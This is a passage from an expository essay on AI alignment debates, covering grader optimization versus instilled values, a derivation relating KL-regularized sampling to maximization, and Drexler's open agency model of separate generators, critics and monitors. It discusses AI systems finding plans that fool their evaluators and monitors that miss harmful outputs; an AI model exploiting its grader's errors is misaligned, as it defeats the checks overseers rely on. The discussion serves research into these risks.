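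Turner accepts that such an agent can make serious mistakes. A commenter, tailcalled, suggested that the boy who values hard work might read about neurosurgery, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent, and die. Turner agreed, but said the boy would have stumbled on the error rather than looked for it. Another critic, Wei Dai, doubted that not looking for errors is enough protection, since people who consider only a few ideas at a time still join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to consider as many ideas as that society does.

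Vivek Hebbar described one way an agent might avoid its own evaluator's errors. Suppose the agent considers searching very widely and taking whichever plan scores highest. If its evaluator accounts for its own tendency to overrate some plans, it will predict a bad result and give this search a low score, so the agent won't carry it out. Turner likewise expects agents that can think about their own reasoning to avoid searches that would fool them. The safeguard works only if the agent can identify roughly where its evaluator fails. Turner's distinction would be less plausible if agents trained to value a result directly still sought out their own evaluators' errors as they became more capable.

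### Whether instilling values avoids the problem

Shah's main objection is that developers still have to instil the values in the AI somehow, and this can go wrong too. The mother might try to teach her son to value hard work but instead teach him to value difficult challenges. He would then enrol in ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades. In the diamond example, a developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and so train an AI that values pictures.

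Turner answers that imperfect values can still be useful. Most people who like sweets would still like them if they no longer salivated on hearing the word. Someone who cares slightly more about grades and someone who cares slightly more about learning will both probably do well at school. But a single badly overrated plan can ruin a grader optimizer, a system that searches every plan for the highest score. Turner writes that such a system directs its search against the grader instead of being guided by values.

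This answers the objection when a value is slightly off, but not when it has the wrong target. Shah's AI wants pictures rather than diamonds, and it will use all its ability to get them. Turner agrees that a superintelligent AI that valued paperclips and not people would be fatal. They still disagree about which kind of training error is more likely and how bad each would be.

One argument for instilling values is that it requires only one thing to go right, whereas grader optimization needs both an actor that seeks high scores and a grader that resists it. Shah replied that the size of the errors matters, not their number. If the two parts of a grader system each had a 1% chance of failing, the system would fail at most 2% of the time. Instilling values would be much worse if it failed 30% of the time.

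*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a later essay by Turner, still calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. For a fair test, researchers could train one group of models to seek a grader's approval and another to pursue the intended result directly, with the same amount of human feedback for each. They could then increase both groups' ability to plan and compare the harm each causes. If the models trained to pursue the result directly did no better, Turner's recommendation would lose much of its support. The reward-hacking experiments described earlier don't make this comparison. They show the effects of training against a flawed evaluator, but not whether the resulting model has high scores as its goal.

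### Sampling plans and maximizing scores

A related dispute is about whether using a generative model to sample plans that are likely to achieve a goal differs from searching for the highest-scoring plan. Charles Foster argued that it does, because the two programs contain different code and produce very different outputs. In reply, tailcalled argued that sampling can also be described as maximizing, with a penalty for departing from what the model would normally write.

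Let M be the generative model's distribution over plans, called the prior, and let u(x) be the score of plan x. The system chooses a new distribution Π to maximize

expected score under Π − β × KL(Π‖M)

where β sets the cost of moving away from the prior. To solve this, define

Π*(x) = M(x) × exp(u(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

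β × log Z − β × KL(Π‖Π*)

Only the last term depends on Π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is Π = Π*. This formula also links reinforcement learning to best-of-n.

When β is very large, every plan keeps almost exactly its prior probability, so the formula is close to ordinary sampling. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches maximizing, with all the probability moving to the highest-scoring plan that the prior allows. The table shows what happens between these extremes for three invented plans.

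| β | Ordinary plan (prior 99%, score 1) | Clever plan (prior 1%, score 5) | Plan that fools the grader (prior 1 in a million, score 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 99.1% |

Halving β from 2 to 1 raises the probability of the plan that fools the grader from about 1% to 99%. A system that looks like a safe sampler at one value of β can therefore behave like a maximizer at a lower one.

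Sampling only from successful plans also fits the formula. If every successful plan gets the same score and every failure gets minus infinity, Π* is the prior restricted to successes. If failures get finite scores, they keep some probability, so the match is only approximate.

Foster's point still holds for individual outputs. Suppose GPT-3 has to write 600 tokens (pieces of words) praising a company. One method samples five essays and returns the one a classifier rates most positive. Another searches all possible texts for the highest combination of positivity and log probability, and might return "good" repeated 600 times. If a natural essay has about eight plausible continuations at each token, there are about 10⁵⁴² natural essays, each with a tiny probability. A repetitive text with probability 10⁻²⁰ would be far more likely than any one of them, but sampling would almost never produce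 it. The exact search that returned empty translations failed in a similar way.

The divergence in the formula is a property of the whole distribution, whereas the second method penalizes each text separately. Conditional sampling therefore solves a maximization problem over distributions rather than searching for the best single plan. The two coincide only when β is so small that one plan has nearly all the probability.

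This also connects the dispute to Bensinger's argument. Sampling only from successes raises the probability of each successful plan, as a quantilizer does for the plans in its top-ranked share. A quantilizer caps this increase in advance, but with sampling only from successes, the increase grows as the goal gets harder. If only one plan in a million would succeed, each successful plan becomes a million times as likely.

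Foster and tailcalled disagreed about what conditioning on such rare successes would do. Foster expected it mostly to produce nonsense, while tailcalled thought that a capable enough system might find plans with large and reliable effects on the world. Researchers could test this by conditioning a generator on rarer and rarer successes and checking the results independently. It would count against Foster's view if the samples exploited errors as often as a maximizer's outputs do. If the samples stayed ordinary and useful even for very rare successes, the formula would still be true but would give little reason to worry about sampling.

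### How much of the work the generator does

If a generator produces good plans, an evaluator may have little left to do. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about the long-term future of AI, claims that generating proposals is most of the work of solving any interestingly large problem. A Go program, for example, chooses among complete moves, each of which already matters to the game. Its search would be far harder if it had to choose among tiny muscle movements that eventually put a stone on the board.

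With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, picking out the 600-token essay from all possible texts of that length takes roughly 9,400 bits. If natural essays have eight plausible continuations per token, picking out one of them takes only 1,800 bits. The generator has therefore done about 7,600 bits of narrowing before the evaluator scores anything, while choosing the best of a thousand essays adds at most 10 bits.

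Sourbut notes that choosing among a few hundred or a few thousand plans can still raise quality by several standard deviations if the evaluator is good enough. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect evaluator would pick a plan about 3.2 standard deviations above average from a thousand. If the evaluator's scores are also normally distributed but have a correlation of only 0.3 with quality, the gain is about one standard deviation.

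The claim is about where a system's ability comes from, and its faults may come from somewhere else. Choosing among a thousand candidates can still make a rare harm common if the evaluator favours it. A generator could supply nearly all of a system's ability while the evaluator caused most of the avoidable harm.

If weak generators could match strong ones on large, open-ended problems just by drawing more candidates, that would count against Sourbut's claim. In the programming experiments, some weak models never matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, which supports the claim. Formal proofs are a partial exception, since a perfect checker can make up for a weaker generator. Sourbut also expects general planning to remain important for new problems, where a system may need to run experiments before it can make good proposals.

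### Separate systems for proposing and judging

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed the open agency model, which separates the generator from the evaluator. Generative models write a range of plans, and separate critics compare them and help people choose one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and schedules, while monitors check the results and people revise the plan.

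Drexler contrasts the open agency model with a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In an open agency, people can reject a plan before anything happens, and most plans are discarded. Separating the roles doesn't require weak systems, since the same very capable AI model could fill several of them. Drexler thinks this approach suits long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be better for fast tasks such as driving.

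Drexler says in a later comment that the people and critics who choose a plan need to understand it, but may not need to understand how the generator produced it. A developer could therefore use a generator whose internal workings nobody understands, as long as it explains its plans clearly. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans.

This arrangement addresses part of Turner's argument. A generator that answers a prompt is not inherently optimized for the critics' approval. But training it on the critics' verdicts may recreate the actor that looks for high scores. Turner also warns against trying to fix such a design by adding graders. Extra critics would help little if, like the safety judges described earlier, they often missed the same harmful outputs.

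The model gives less protection against the danger Bensinger describes. If nearly every plan that achieves a goal is lethal, having a separate system write the plans doesn't make them safer. The critics would have to reject almost all of them, including some whose danger appears only when several harmless-looking steps combine. Small steps and fixed budgets might stop such a plan early, but might also make the original goal impossible to achieve.

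A trial could compare an open agency with a single agent by giving both the same models, computation and long projects, and hiding hazards in some of the plans. Drexler's model would look much weaker if the separate critics and monitors missed as many hazards as the single agent did. It would also have little practical use if keeping the roles apart slowed projects so much that developers routinely recombined them.
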